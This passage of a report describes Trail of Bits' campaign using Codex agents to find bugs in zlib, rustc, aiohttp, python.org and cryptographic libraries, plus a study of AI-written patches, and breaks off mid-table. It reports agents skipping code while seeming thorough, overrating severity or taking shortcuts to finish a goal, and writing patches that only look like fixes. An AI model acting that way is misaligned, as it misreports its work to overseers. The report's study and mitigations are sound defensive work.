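The goal was to find remotely exploitable bugs, and only some of these come close. The iostream2 flaw does, because an attacker only has to supply a file, but it is in an optional add-on. The flaws in `inflateSync`, `inflatePrime` and `deflatePrime` can be triggered only if a program calls those functions, and few programs do. In 2016 Dinaburg and Cuoq listed `inflateSync` and `inflatePrime` among the functions their tests did not reach, because typical programs don't call them, and ten years later both turned out to contain memory errors.

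The `gzdopen` and `gzopen` flaws do not corrupt memory, so ASan would not have detected them. An engineer or an agent probably found them by reading the source or comparing zlib's behaviour with its documentation.

The `gzwrite` flaw, CVE-2026-85091, is the one the backpressure harness is most likely to have found, although Trail of Bits has not said which harness found it. Debian's *CVE-2026-85091* explains the cause. When a program gives zlib a block of data to write, zlib stores the block's memory address in a pointer. If the write failed, zlib returned an error but did not reset the pointer. The next call treated the old pointer as a position in zlib's own buffer, calculated an invalid location for the new data, and wrote past the end of the buffer.

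Outside researchers found the same bug. The developers credit a user called mat-mo alongside Trail of Bits. VulnCheck's *zlib 1.2.11 through 1.3.2 Heap Buffer Overflow via Stale gzwrite Pointer* credits Ali Firas and Michael Mullins, without saying whether they used AI, and rates the severity at 8.3 out of 10. The CVE became public on 3 September, two months before zlib 1.4, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-85091* (2026).

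At first the CVE covered only version 1.3.1.2 and later. Adler had added support for non-blocking connections to that version on 8 December 2025, according to zlib's change log (2025). Further analysis extended the range back to version 1.2.11, released in January 2017, because any failed write can leave the bad pointer behind, for example when the program at the other end of a pipe quits. In the older versions, the bug occurs only if the calling program also clears the error and carries on. The 2016 audit could not have caught the bug because it examined an earlier version. 7ASecurity audited an affected version, but the bug is not among its ten findings.

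Trail of Bits does not appear to have published the harness or a full account of the findings. Its programme page listed neither on 5 November, the day after the release. Until it does, outsiders cannot rerun the campaign or check which of the eight findings came from fuzzing.

### Cheap fuzzing for attackers and defenders

Trail of Bits warns that the campaign's methods help attackers as well as defenders. Fuzzing a new target properly used to require someone who could write harnesses, understand which uses of a library are valid and recognise harmless crashes. Few people could do this, which kept casual attackers away from most software. A skilled researcher can now cover many more targets, because each one takes a day or less to set up instead of weeks. Someone with little skill can start a goal and supervise it. The firm therefore concludes that defenders should run these campaigns on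 their own code before attackers do.

The claim about unskilled attackers is the weaker part of the argument. Later in July, Trail of Bits wrote that /goal still depends on an expert who knows where to look and can verify the results. Attackers can tolerate more false alarms than maintainers can, and they need only one exploitable bug. But turning a sanitizer report into a working attack takes more work, and the published zlib findings do not include a working attack.

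The list of finders in zlib 1.4 is evidence that many people can now find such bugs. Besides Trail of Bits, it includes at least a dozen other people and groups, and one AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The model found that skipping ahead in a new gzip file could write leftover memory into the output. OpenAI's restrictions on its specialised cyber models therefore do not stop others from doing this kind of work.

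Some users still lack the `gzwrite` fix. Debian has added it to the zlib package in its trixie release, but lists the package in the older bookworm release as vulnerable.

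## Searching the Rust compiler for variants of known bugs

Kevin Valerio, an engineer at Trail of Bits, built a system to find new bugs in rustc, the compiler that translates Rust source code into instructions a processor can run. Rust is a programming language that many companies choose for its protection against memory errors. The system collects reports of old compiler bugs and has Codex agents look for new ones with the same cause.

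### Why a compiler bug matters

A bug in zlib affects programs that use zlib, but a compiler bug can affect any program the compiler builds, even one whose source code contains no mistakes. Reading the source code will not reveal the error, because it exists only in the compiled program. Fixing the compiler does not repair programs that an older version built, so someone must recompile and redistribute each one.

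Rust also guarantees more than most languages. Most Rust code is "safe Rust", which roughly means code without the keyword `unsafe`, and the compiler is supposed to reject any safe code that could misuse memory. The Rust Project's *Project Zero*, a plan to fix every known gap in that guarantee, cites studies at Microsoft and elsewhere that trace 70% of vulnerabilities to memory errors. The checks behind the guarantee complicate the compiler, and according to *An Empirical Study of Rust-Specific Bugs* (2025), they cause a class of bugs that is less common in traditional compilers.

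One kind of compiler bug is a soundness hole, a gap in the checks through which the compiler accepts a program it should reject. It should reject this one:

```rust
let r;
{
    let x = 5;
    r = &x;
}
println!("{r}");
```

Here `r` refers to `x`, but `x` stops existing at the closing brace, so the last line would read memory that the program may already have reused. The compiler normally reports an error. If it has a soundness hole, it will compile equivalent code written in a more roundabout way.

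Rust's issue 25860, from 2015, is a hole of this kind. A function's signature can imply that one reference stays valid at least as long as another. When a programmer stores the function in a variable of a slightly different type, the compiler can lose that condition and treat a short-lived reference as one that lasts as long as the program runs. The Rust Project says that simple fixes for its open soundness bugs would also break valid code, so it first has to rebuild parts of the type system.

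In a miscompilation, the compiler turns correct source code into a program that does something else. The Rust team's *Announcing Rust 1.98.1* (2026) describes an example. Rust programs sometimes choose which function to call at run time by looking up its address in a table. Rust 1.98.0 sometimes built a table with a null pointer, which points to nothing, in place of a function's address. A program that used that entry would probably crash, but its behaviour would be undefined, so it could do anything else instead.

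Miscompilations can also go unnoticed for a long time. In July 2026, the Rust team's *Announcing Rust 1.97.1* (2026) reported one in LLVM, which rustc uses to optimise programs and generate machine code. The bug had existed since at least Rust 1.87, ten versions earlier, and was found after a change in 1.97.0 made it more likely to occur. Neither announcement connects its bug with Patch the Planet.

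### When a soundness hole counts as a vulnerability

Under the Rust Project's *Security policy*, the project's security team decides case by case whether a soundness bug counts as a vulnerability. The policy assumes that users trust the code they compile, so it excludes attacks that depend on compiling a malicious project. A soundness bug therefore matters mainly when an honest programmer could trigger it by accident, and the Rust Project says that the known ones have "rarely if ever" affected software in real use. It still wants to fix them all because it expects that somebody will eventually base an attack on one.

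Some systems do compile untrusted code. *Mitigating Bugs in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Gerhorst and colleagues, 2025) examines using Rust to protect eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel. Linux already checks these programs with a verifier, and the Rust compiler would add another check. An attacker could then deliberately write code that exploits a soundness hole. The paper's example attack combines issue 25860 with a flaw in the Linux verifier. The paper puts the number of soundness bugs relevant to its design at between 34 and 94.

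An agent told only to find soundness holes would therefore produce many correct reports that the Rust Project might not treat as security problems. Much of Valerio's system is meant to filter these out.

### Valerio's pipeline

Before language models, engineers usually did variant analysis by writing a query that described a faulty pattern and running it over many codebases. Trail of Bits' *2025 Year in Review* lists mrva among the firm's tools for this. It runs queries for the code-analysis engine CodeQL across several projects at once. An agent can also recognise the same mistake in code that looks too different to match a query. Trail of Bits built its agent pipeline for old CVEs in a day and described the output as "almost exclusively high-signal", but gave no numbers.

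Valerio's version for Rust starts by downloading every issue in the project's tracker labelled P-critical, which Rust's maintainers use for bugs they want fixed first. The tracker is probably a richer source of bugs than a list of CVEs, since a soundness bug that the project does not consider a vulnerability may never get a CVE.

However, the label measures urgency rather than danger. A release that can no longer compile a popular library may be P-critical without being a security problem, and some dangerous bugs have a lower priority. For example, in an issue from October 2023, the compiler mishandled code that mixes processor features. Maintainers marked it as both a miscompilation and a soundness bug but labelled it P-high, so a search that starts from P-critical issues would not use it.

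An orchestrator, which coordinates the agents, reads the issues and starts a separate Codex session for each. Suppose an old issue reports that the compiler removed an array bounds check because it wrongly concluded that the check could never fail. The agent for that issue receives a short prompt to find a security bug with the same root cause, and one sentence about the risk, such as "an optimisation removes a safety check that the program needs". It does not receive the full technical explanation of the old bug, so it is free to look at other optimisations and checks.

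Before the agent starts searching, a gate checks whether the old issue was a real vulnerability. If it was only a slow build or a confusing error message, the system skips the search. The other two labels, "no_variant" and "bug_found", evidently record how a search ended.

Two language models then judge every candidate. The first checks that the bug poses a real security risk. The second focuses on the proof of concept and checks whether the bug could cause harm under Rust's threat model. In the array example, a convincing proof of concept would be a small program in safe Rust that reads past the end of an array. A candidate is kept only if both judges accept it.

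The second judge is a different model from the first, presumably because two runs of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. If each judge wrongly accepted 20% of false candidates and their errors were unrelated, both would accept only 4%. If their errors always coincided, the second judge would remove no further false candidates. Requiring both judges to agree also means rejecting more real bugs. Two judges that each accept 90% of real bugs would together accept only 81%, again assuming unrelated errors. These percentages are illustrative, as Trail of Bits has not published the judges' error rates or named the models.

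Finally, before anyone drafts a report, a person checks that the bug exists in the current upstream code and that nobody has reported it on GitHub. The duplicate check matters more than usual because the search begins with known bugs, and the Rust developers who fixed them may have looked for variants too. Rust's procedure for handling vulnerabilities includes auditing the code for similar problems.

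### Two fixes in Rust 1.98

Trail of Bits says every Rust bug it submitted through Patch the Planet came from this pipeline. On 28 July, the firm said two of them, a soundness hole and a miscompilation, were patched in Rust 1.98, which was still in testing. That version became the stable release on 20 August. The Rust team's *Rust 1.98.0* (2026) covers the main new features but doesn't mention either fix.

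The Rust Project probably handled both as ordinary bugs. Its policy for vulnerabilities is to prepare fixes in private, reserve a CVE and publish everything on an agreed date. Trail of Bits mentioned no CVE for either bug and announced the patches about three weeks before most users could install them. If so, the bugs were real and worth fixing, but perhaps less serious than the pipeline's judges indicated.

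Trail of Bits has not published the issue numbers, so it is hard to find what Rust's maintainers wrote about the bugs. It also has not said how many P-critical issues went into the pipeline, how many candidates the judges rejected, or how many reports the maintainers turned down. Two confirmed fixes show that the method can find new bugs in a heavily audited compiler, but not how often it succeeds or what each success costs.

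The bugs do not appear in the programme's early public results either. The launch-day list (Trail of Bits, 2026) includes 14 pull requests for RustCrypto, a set of cryptographic libraries written in Rust, but none for the Rust compiler.

According to Trail of Bits, Rust's maintainers assumed a whole team was finding the bugs, when it was one engineer using /goal. The firm presents this as a success, but it also means one person can now give maintainers as much to read as a team could. That person doesn't need OpenAI's backing either. In August, *rust-in-peace* (Sergei G, 2026) described a self-built pipeline of agents that had searched popular Rust packages, Chromium's Rust components and Codex itself.

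The Rust Foundation, a non-profit that supports the language, is paying for a full-time engineer to deal with such reports. According to its announcement, *An AI Security Engineer in Residence for the Rust Ecosystem*, the engineer will look for bugs in Rust and its most important packages, and separate exploitable bugs from false positives before they reach a maintainer. The money comes from a $12.5 million fund for open-source security that the Linux Foundation announced in March.

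### Letting Codex draft the goal

From this and other runs, Trail of Bits drew three rules for using /goal: let Codex draft the goal, define the outcome rather than the steps to reach it, and give each agent one outcome.

Engineers' most frequent tip was to have Codex write the prompt. One engineer wanted to search kubernetes-client, a library for programs that control the server-management system Kubernetes. The engineer typed two rough sentences asking Codex to write a goal, based on the threat model, for finding a single critical bug that would allow remote code execution in a normal setup.

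Codex turned this into a draft of two dense paragraphs. The draft specified what the attacker could control, such as replies from a server, and ruled out any finding that required more, such as access to the user's configuration files or an administrator's password. The agent had to check for duplicates, produce a harmless proof of concept, and stop after one valid bug.

The exclusions are probably the most useful part, because without them an agent could satisfy the request with an "attack" that works only for someone who already controls the machine. Trail of Bits also asks Codex to look for such shortcuts in its own draft and rule them out before the run begins. When engineers find a new one during a run, they exclude it in the next version of the prompt.

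Much of this detail comes from the threat model, which the engineers cited in almost every goal they ran. The file, named THREAT_MODEL.md, defines which bugs are valid but gives the agent no instructions for finding them. Trail of Bits recommends that every open-source project write one, and it can also help filter reports from outsiders.

### How much to tell the agent

Trail of Bits advises engineers to describe the result they want in as much detail as necessary and to say almost nothing about how to reach it. An engineer who wants Codex to find a bug by fuzzing should write only "use fuzzing". Telling Codex to build a new harness would stop it from using an existing one that might be just as good, and telling it to extend the existing one would rule out something better.

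The firm does not follow this advice strictly. The kubernetes-client draft lists the kinds of code to examine first, including code that unpacks archives or loads plugins. Codex wrote the list, so in practice the rule seems to be that engineers should leave the choice of path to the model.

A description of the outcome can also be too narrow. In one trial, engineers gave Codex the exact root cause of a known bug and asked for variants, but it found none. When they replaced the explanation with one sentence describing the general class of bug, Codex found many bugs, and Trail of Bits reported nine of them. The project, which the firm does not name, had merged fixes for three by 28 July.

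This result supports using one-sentence descriptions in the Rust pipeline, but the narrow search was harder because sharing an exact cause is a much stricter condition than belonging to a general class. Some of the nine bugs may therefore not be variants of the original. The codebase may also have contained no exact variants, in which case finding none was correct. The broader search was more useful for fixing more bugs, but checking whether a particular mistake occurs elsewhere would still require the narrow one.

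A very broad goal causes a different problem. One of the worst prompts in the programme asked Codex only to find bugs in a named project. Codex could not determine when it had finished, so it kept running and reported bugs with no practical effect.

When Codex reports no bugs in a heavily audited project, Trail of Bits treats that as an intermediate result and instructs the agent in its goal to keep searching. The risk is that an agent that isn't allowed to stop without a finding will eventually report a weak one, which makes independent judges more important. The Rust pipeline reduces this risk by accepting "no_variant" as a result, since an old bug may have been a one-off.

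### One outcome per agent

The Rust pipeline divides the work by known bug, so that an agent studying a fault in one optimisation does not also have to think about a fault in the type checker. Engineers split the zlib search by part of the library instead, because Codex tended to neglect one outcome when a goal contained two.

Separate sessions also have drawbacks. Two agents may find the same bug, and an agent that sees only one old issue cannot detect a pattern across several. The duplicate check deals with repeated findings, but Trail of Bits does not describe any step that compares the old issues with one another.

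### Checking what an agent has read

Codex tends to skip parts of a codebase even when an engineer asks it to read everything, so it may report no bugs after reading only part of the code. Trail of Bits built a tool called aicov that records which lines Codex has read, so that neither the engineer nor the agent has to rely on Codex's own account of what it read.

The firm has also released *agentcov*, which does the same job and may be the public version of aicov. It logs the commands an agent uses to display files and works out which lines each one showed. If an agent prints lines 1 to 40 of a 500-line file, the tool marks 40 lines as read and 460 as unread. It reports files the agent never opened as having no coverage. It counts lines that appeared only in search results separately, because an agent that sees a matching line may not have read the surrounding function. If the tool can't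 interpret a command, it records the command as unknown rather than marking the whole file as read.

The security company Asymmetric Research built a similar prototype after facing the same question, and uses it to compare prompts, models and repeated runs. Such tools can show that an agent missed a file, but not whether it understood the lines it read.

Incomplete reading reduces performance, at least when agents repair code. The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* describes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it different shares of the code they needed for a repair. The success rate rose sharply only once the models were shown more than half of the important places, while extra, irrelevant code did little harm. Showing them more of the needed code helped much less on harder tasks, where they often failed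 even with the right code. Searching for an unknown bug is a different task, but a model cannot find a bug by reading code if it never reads the lines involved.

### Turning old CVEs into search rules

Codex wrote Semgrep rules from past CVEs, which is a more traditional kind of variant analysis. Each rule had to flag the vulnerable version of a program but not the patched one.

For example, a program might copy as many bytes as a network message specifies, and the patch might add a check on that number. A rule would fail if it matched every copy operation, because it would also match the patched version, or if it was too specific to match even the vulnerable version. To pass, Codex has to write a rule that captures the difference between the two versions, such as one that matches a copy only when its length comes from a message and hasn't been checked.

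A useless rule can still pass the test. If the patch also renamed a variable, a rule that looked for the old name would pass but find nothing in any other program. Passing shows that a rule can distinguish two versions of one program, but only running it on other code can show whether it detects the underlying mistake.

Trail of Bits has not said how many rules it ran or how many of the 11 matches were vulnerabilities. The rules may still be worth keeping, because Semgrep can run them without a language model. A project could therefore apply them to every new pull request at little cost and catch repeats of old mistakes.

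### Keycloak

The two potential flaws in the SAML code of Keycloak, the login server, came from a general search rather than from variant analysis. Trail of Bits has not explained how the flaws work.

An earlier flaw in the same part of Keycloak, unrelated to the programme, shows what can go wrong there. With SAML, a company's login service sends Keycloak a response containing an assertion, which is a statement such as "this user is Alice". A digital signature proves that the assertion is genuine. The login service can sign the whole response or only the assertion, and it can also encrypt the assertion.

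According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-2092*, Keycloak did not properly check encrypted assertions when the overall response was unsigned. An attacker with a valid signed assertion, for instance from an ordinary account, could build a new response around it and insert an encrypted assertion naming someone else. Keycloak could then log the attacker in as that person. Red Hat rated the flaw "important".

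Such an attack causes no memory error and does not crash Keycloak, so a sanitizer would not detect it. To recognise the bug, an agent has to know which statements Keycloak should trust, and to trace the code that decides whether to trust them. A threat model can supply that knowledge, for example by specifying that an ordinary user may send any response but must never be able to log in as somebody else.

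## Repairs to Python projects and cryptographic libraries

zlib's users waited until November for a release that fixed Trail of Bits' findings. The maintainers of aiohttp, the Python networking library, had fixed theirs in a release by 22 June, the day OpenAI announced the programme.

### aiohttp

Programs use aiohttp to fetch and serve web pages. Its mostly volunteer maintainers, aio-libs, say Trail of Bits privately reported ten issues in June, which led to eight CVEs. A professional audit the year before had led to five. The group issues a CVE for anything that could plausibly affect users, so other projects might have issued fewer for the same bugs.

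One flaw involved cookies, the small pieces of data that a website gives a client and gets back with each later request. Many cookies prove that a user has logged in. If auth.example.com sets a cookie without naming a wider domain, the client must return it only to that exact host. aiohttp followed this rule, but when a program saved its cookies to a file, the file did not record the restriction. After reloading the cookies, aiohttp would also send that cookie to sub.auth.example.com. Whoever ran that subdomain could then use a login cookie to impersonate the user.

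aiohttp now saves the restriction with the cookie. The patch, which Kelaiya (2026), in *python3-aiohttp*, reproduces in full, is by the maintainer J. Nick Koston and dates from 7 June. Koston added 35 lines to the library and 135 lines of tests. One test documents a gap that remains: files saved by older versions lack the restriction, so cookies loaded from them can still reach subdomains after an upgrade.

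A second flaw involved digest authentication, which lets a client prove that it has a password without sending it. The server sends a challenge, and the client replies with a digest, a scrambled value computed from the challenge and the password. If a program requested a page from site A and A redirected it to site B, B could send its own challenge and receive a digest made with the password for A. B's owner could then try to work out the password. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54276* (2026), an attacker would probably need a further flaw in site A to cause the redirect, and would get the password only if the cryptography was weak or someone had reused the password. aiohttp now answers another site's challenge only if the original site has declared that the two share a login.

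Four of the eight fixes concern memory limits that aiohttp applied too late or not at all. A server has to limit what it stores for each client, or one client can fill the server's memory and stop it from serving anyone else. aiohttp limited the length of each line in a request, but its faster parser, written in C, checked each piece separately as it arrived. With a limit of 8,000 bytes, for example, a 20,000-byte line could pass in five pieces of 4,000. The parser now checks the total length received so far.

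aiohttp also had no limit on pipelining, in which a client sends more requests before the server has answered the first. A client could keep one request running while any number of others queued behind it. The server now stops reading from the connection when the queue is full.

According to Trail of Bits, the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours, seven of them in a single five-hour window, but aio-libs says it merged them "a couple of days later". The two accounts can both be true if Trail of Bits timed the work and aio-libs counted from when the reports arrived.

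Much of the speed came from Koston. The release notes, *github aio-libs/aiohttp v3.14.1*, credit him, under the user name bdraco, with seven of the eight fixes. They also list two more of his fixes with pull request numbers in the same short range, which may explain why aio-libs counted ten issues and Trail of Bits listed eight fixes.

Some users waited much longer for fixes. On 18 August, ten weeks after Koston wrote the cookie fix, Cisco engineer Darsh Kelaiya submitted it to Yocto, a toolkit for building Linux systems for devices. Debian's *CVE-2026-54277* lists the aiohttp package in the trixie release as still vulnerable to the line-length flaw.

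### Hardening python.org

Many people download Python from python.org, so an attacker who could replace a file there could attack them without finding a bug in Python itself. Trail of Bits worked on the website's code and on the scripts that publish new releases. By launch day the maintainers had merged seven of its pull requests, and two more were under review.

The first added zizmor, the scanner for insecure build scripts. GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs such scripts, called workflows, when someone changes a project's code. If a workflow copies the title of each pull request into a command, a stranger could put their own command in a title, and GitHub's machine would run it, possibly with access to the project's passwords. zizmor searches workflows for mistakes like this. Trail of Bits fixed everything it flagged and added the scan to the site's automatic checks, so it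 also covers later changes.

Workflows are attractive targets because many can publish software. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) counts around 56,000 code repositories whose workflows refer to the standard tool for uploading to PyPI, the Python package site. About 22% of them use "trusted publishing", in which PyPI accepts a short-lived credential issued to the workflow instead of a stored password. This leaves no long-lived password to steal, but anyone who controls the workflow can publish the package. bernat.tech's *Defense in Depth* describes an attack that stole over 3,300 secrets through workflows in more than 570 repositories. PyPI recommended zizmor after a later attack, so support for the tool does not come only from the firm that developed it.

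Trail of Bits also closed an authorization gap in an old version of python.org's API, the interface through which other programs read or change the site's data. Such a gap lets a request succeed even though the sender lacks permission. The firm has not said what someone could have done by exploiting it.

Several other changes affect the records that connect each Python release to its files. A download may have a "sidecar", a small companion file such as a signature that proves the download is genuine. Previously, python.org accepted records in which the sidecar belonged to a different download, as well as new links that used unencrypted HTTP, which someone on the same network can tamper with. The site now compares the records before accepting them. Another change restricts a bulk deletion to the release the administrator named.

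The release scripts also had problems. One could register only some of a release's files and still finish normally; it now stops with an error if that happens. Another passed file names to a remote machine without quoting them, so any text after a semicolon in a name could have run as a second command. The patch for the quoting bug was still under review at launch.

Another patch addressed missing software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the components inside a piece of software. PyCon US's *State of Python Supply Chain Security* (2024) compares them to a "list of ingredients" and notes that US and EU regulations call for them. With an SBOM for every product, companies could have looked up which ones contained Log4j. Python's SBOMs for Windows existed but did not reach users, because the upload script skipped SBOM files named after the installer's full name. SBOMs can also be incomplete.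 aiohttp's SBOM had omitted a parser that the project copies from elsewhere, because GitHub's component-tracking tool could not detect it.

Trail of Bits reported several security issues in python.org but says it is "most proud" of these longer-term improvements. A check that runs on every change can stop a mistake from coming back after it is fixed, even once the engineers have left. This reasoning is sound for mistakes that a scanner can recognise, but zizmor would not have caught the cookie flaw in aiohttp. The benefit is also hard to measure, because nobody can count the attacks that a check prevented.

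### Comparing cryptographic libraries

Cryptographic libraries often have dangerous bugs that make them accept something they should reject, without crashing. Differential testing can expose these bugs because it doesn't depend on a crash.

X.509, the standard for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, provides an example. A certificate authority signs a website's certificate to confirm that a key belongs to a certain name. It can also delegate this power to a second authority and restrict the names that the second one may vouch for. Take this chain:

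1. A trusted authority permits a second authority to vouch only for foo.example.com.
2. The second authority signs a certificate for `*.example.com`.
3. A server presents that certificate to prove that it is bar.example.com.

The asterisk stands for any name in that position, so the certificate covers bar.example.com, for which the second authority has no permission. A library should reject the chain. Python's `cryptography` library accepted it before version 49.0.0, according to NixOS's *python-cryptography verifier accepts wildcard DNS names allowing escape from permittedSubtrees*. The library checked whether the wildcard could match the permitted name, when it should have checked whether every name the wildcard matches was permitted.

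If one library accepted a certificate chain and another rejected it in a differential test, an engineer would read the standard to see which was right. Each library loads certificates and reports errors differently, so Codex wrote the code that connects the libraries to a common test. OpenAI says the team had results within days instead of weeks or months.

The wildcard flaw is not on Trail of Bits' list of first-week results, but the firm knew the code well. It had spent eight months building the verifier with PyCA, the group behind the library, according to its *We build X.509 chains so you don’t have to* (2024). PyCA had also fixed a related wildcard mistake in March 2026. Even people who know a standard well can get the same rule wrong twice, so it is useful to compare their code with someone else's.

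The method can't detect a mistake that every library makes, because their results all match. If the standard is unclear, two libraries may also give different results without either having a bug.

Trail of Bits found several X.509 issues this way and plans to add them to x509-limbo, a shared collection of test certificates. PyCA's `cryptography` project already updates x509-limbo in its automatic checks, according to Chromium's copy of its code history, so a new test case there can catch a later version that reintroduces one of the issues.

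Unlike aiohttp's maintainers, Go's asked for issues without patches. Trail of Bits listed 18 on launch day, all still open. Nine concern X.509. In one, Go creates certificates with the serial number zero, which the standard does not allow. Many of the 18 look like departures from a specification rather than flaws an attacker could use to break into a system, though the list doesn't give their severity.

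### The AES-GCM issue

Differential testing also revealed a problem in how `cryptography` handles AES-GCM, a common encryption method that produces a tag along with each encrypted message. The recipient recomputes the tag with the shared key and rejects the message if the result differs from the tag received. A full tag is 16 bytes, but the standard permits shorter ones, which are easier to guess. A random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of matching a one-byte tag and about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching a four-byte tag.

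PyCA's developers have dealt with short tags before. Alex warned in *GCM tag truncation, backwards compatibility* that most applications would silently accept tags as short as four bytes, and proposed making programmers ask for short tags explicitly. A later function let a program supply the tag after the rest of the message but enforced no minimum length. Rapid7's *CVE-2018-10903* explains that an attacker could send a one-byte tag to a program that did not check the length itself, and that successful forgeries could leak the key. The 2018 fix made the library check a late tag against a minimum length that the programmer sets in advance.

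The 2026 issue concerns the same combination of a short tag and late delivery. The fix makes `cryptography` raise an error when a program configures this combination, presumably because the library previously detected the problem too late. PyCA labels vulnerabilities "SECURITY ISSUE" in cryptography's *Changelog*, which does not mention this fix, so the maintainers probably considered it a correction rather than a vulnerability.

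Other libraries differ much more over tag lengths. Calif's *How to format a ciphertext* compares how several decrypt messages in a format used for secure email. Bouncy Castle checks the tag length when it encrypts with AES-CCM, a similar method, but not when it decrypts, so it accepts a tag of length zero. GnuPG's email tool accepts four-byte tags, although the specification calls for 12 bytes. A differential test would reveal both problems, because a stricter library would reject messages that these accept.

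### RustCrypto

In RustCrypto, Trail of Bits worked mainly on crypto-bigint, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. An RSA key may contain a number of 2,048 bits, while a processor usually handles 64 bits at a time. crypto-bigint stores such a number as a row of smaller ones and carries digits between them, as in long addition on paper. RustCrypto's developers planned to build their RSA library on crypto-bigint, and an arithmetic error would then affect every program that uses that library.

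Maintainers had merged ten pull requests for crypto-bigint by launch day. Several fix errors in rare cases that ordinary tests can easily miss, such as combining a number with a longer one or dividing by a large power of two. Another makes a length check run in finished programs. Developers often leave such checks out of finished programs to save running time, but those are the programs in which an attacker could supply the input.

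At least one of the ten adds support for storing signed numbers through Rust's standard data-conversion library. A separate pull request, for identifiers used in a newer encryption standard, was still open. According to Trail of Bits, the maintainers had wanted some of these features for a while.

### Advice to maintainers who receive AI-written reports

Trail of Bits advises maintainers to remove duplicates first, then filter out false positives and correct severity. Two fixes in aiohttp's release show why it helps to compare the affected lines of code when looking for duplicates. Both bugs were failures to enforce the maximum line length, but one was in the C parser and affected lines that arrived in pieces, while the other was in the Python parser and affected certain lines that arrived whole. A tool that compared only descriptions might have discarded one of them.

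For false positives, the firm's best example is PyCA's security documentation. cryptography's *Security*, the library's policy page, defines a security issue as any case in which the public interface fails to give the guarantees that a reasonable developer would expect from the documentation. It also lists things that don't count:

- **ECB mode.** This old method encrypts identical blocks of data identically, so patterns remain visible. The library offers it but documents it as weak.
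- **Comparisons that take a varying amount of time.** These can reveal a secret, but PyCA wants the reporter to describe a program in which that would happen.
- **A `PanicException`.** This error from the library's Rust code is an ordinary bug, because it leaves the program in a well-defined state.

A model that had not read this page could report all three, and each report would describe the code correctly. The cryptography project's *Known security limitations* adds that the library does not wipe secrets from memory by default, which an agent could also mistake for a new finding.

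The policy also allows some reports that a general filter would reject. PyCA doesn't require a proof of concept, only a reasonable account of how someone could attack the library. It also asks people who are unsure to report privately, since the worst outcome is being asked to file a public issue instead. This advice is sensible for a careful human, but an agent that is unsure about hundreds of findings could flood the maintainers by following it.

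An AGENTS.md file can include instructions for an agent to read such a policy before reporting anything and to drop findings the policy excludes. Trail of Bits did not publish false-positive counts with and without PyCA's documentation, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

aio-libs reached a similar conclusion independently. Its volunteers are writing a threat model that covers 19 parts of aiohttp and marks which protections the library provides and which are up to the applications that use it. The group expects AI agents to check their reports against it, and it updates the document after each new advisory.

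Maintainers quoted on Trail of Bits' programme page describe the same problem. One wrote that other AI-generated reports are usually right that a bug exists but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". The firm chose which comments to publish, so they are weak evidence of how satisfied participants were on average.

Severity depends even more on facts outside the code, which is probably why models overrate it without written criteria. aiohttp's digest flaw has a published score of 6.3 out of 10 because the attack needs a particular redirect and does not reveal the password directly, though it sounds critical because the code sends proof of a password to a stranger's site. The prompt can also encourage overrating, since an agent told to find a critical bug can finish sooner by calling a minor one critical. With written criteria, the agent can check its rating against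 a rule, for example that an attack requiring a second flaw elsewhere is medium at most. aio-libs has included severity levels in its new plan for handling incidents.

Published severity scores can also be wrong. aiohttp's advisory gives the cookie flaw 1.3 out of 10, and Red Hat (2026) also rates it low. But Intruder, a security company that tracks CVEs, lists a second score, 7.5 (high), as the primary one. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-54279* (2026) reproduces the details behind that score, which describe an attack that makes a service unavailable and exposes no data. In fact, the flaw can expose a login cookie and takes nothing offline. An administrator who sorted updates by the higher score would deal with the cookie flaw before the digest flaw, although aiohttp itself scores the digest flaw much higher.

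## The dispute over whether AI-written patches work

A maintainer wrote nearly all of aiohttp's fixes, but Trail of Bits also has AI agents write patches. In August 2026 the password-manager company 1Password published a study in which more than half of the AI-written patches failed. Trail of Bits replied in September that the study was misleading.

### How a patch can fail

Suppose a web server offers the files in a folder called `public`, and an attacker requests `../payslips.pdf`. The two dots mean "the folder above", so the server sends a file it should keep private.

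One patch makes the download function reject any name containing `../`, but the server has the same flaw in a separate function that produces preview images. The attacker can still read `../payslips.pdf` by requesting a preview of it.

Another patch makes both functions reject every name with two dots in a row. That stops the attack, but customers can no longer download legitimate files such as `minutes..final.pdf`.

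A third patch copies the requested name into a 256-byte block of memory to clean it up, but doesn't check the name's length. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory, so the patch adds a new flaw.

A good patch would identify the file the request really refers to and serve it only if it is inside `public`. Blocking particular characters is less reliable, since an attacker may find another way to write them.

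Ordinary tests can miss all of these failures. A project's tests mostly check that permitted requests work, and they may not include a file with two dots in its name. Repeating the original attack shows only that this one request now fails. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on research that similarly found that AI tools can stop a crash without fixing the bug behind it, and that benchmark scores often don't reflect the difference.

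### The FLAWED study

1Password published *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* on 6 August 2026 as the first project of its new research team, Off-by-1 Labs. The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects". In the study, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with the looser safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic give verified defenders.

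The researchers chose six serious vulnerabilities, in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ, the programming framework Spring AI, and Google's Gemini CLI coding tool. All became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026. Keith Hoodlet, who heads the lab, told Bressers (2026), in the podcast interview *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that they chose recent vulnerabilities because models have often seen the fixes for older ones during training, which makes the models look better at patching than they are. The researchers also excluded easy repairs by requiring that each official fix change several files, functions or paths through the code.

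Each model worked under three conditions: writing a patch in one attempt, revising its patch with the help of an automatic check, or exploring the code freely. The researchers combined these with nine prompts per vulnerability, some of which gave wrong information about the cause or the fix. The two models ran each combination 20 times, producing 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked up the official fix.

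Both language models graded each patch, and the researchers averaged the results. The model that wrote the patch graded it in a fresh session. The first two figures below come from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), a summary that the company updated on 26 October. The other three come from TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

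| Result of the patch | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
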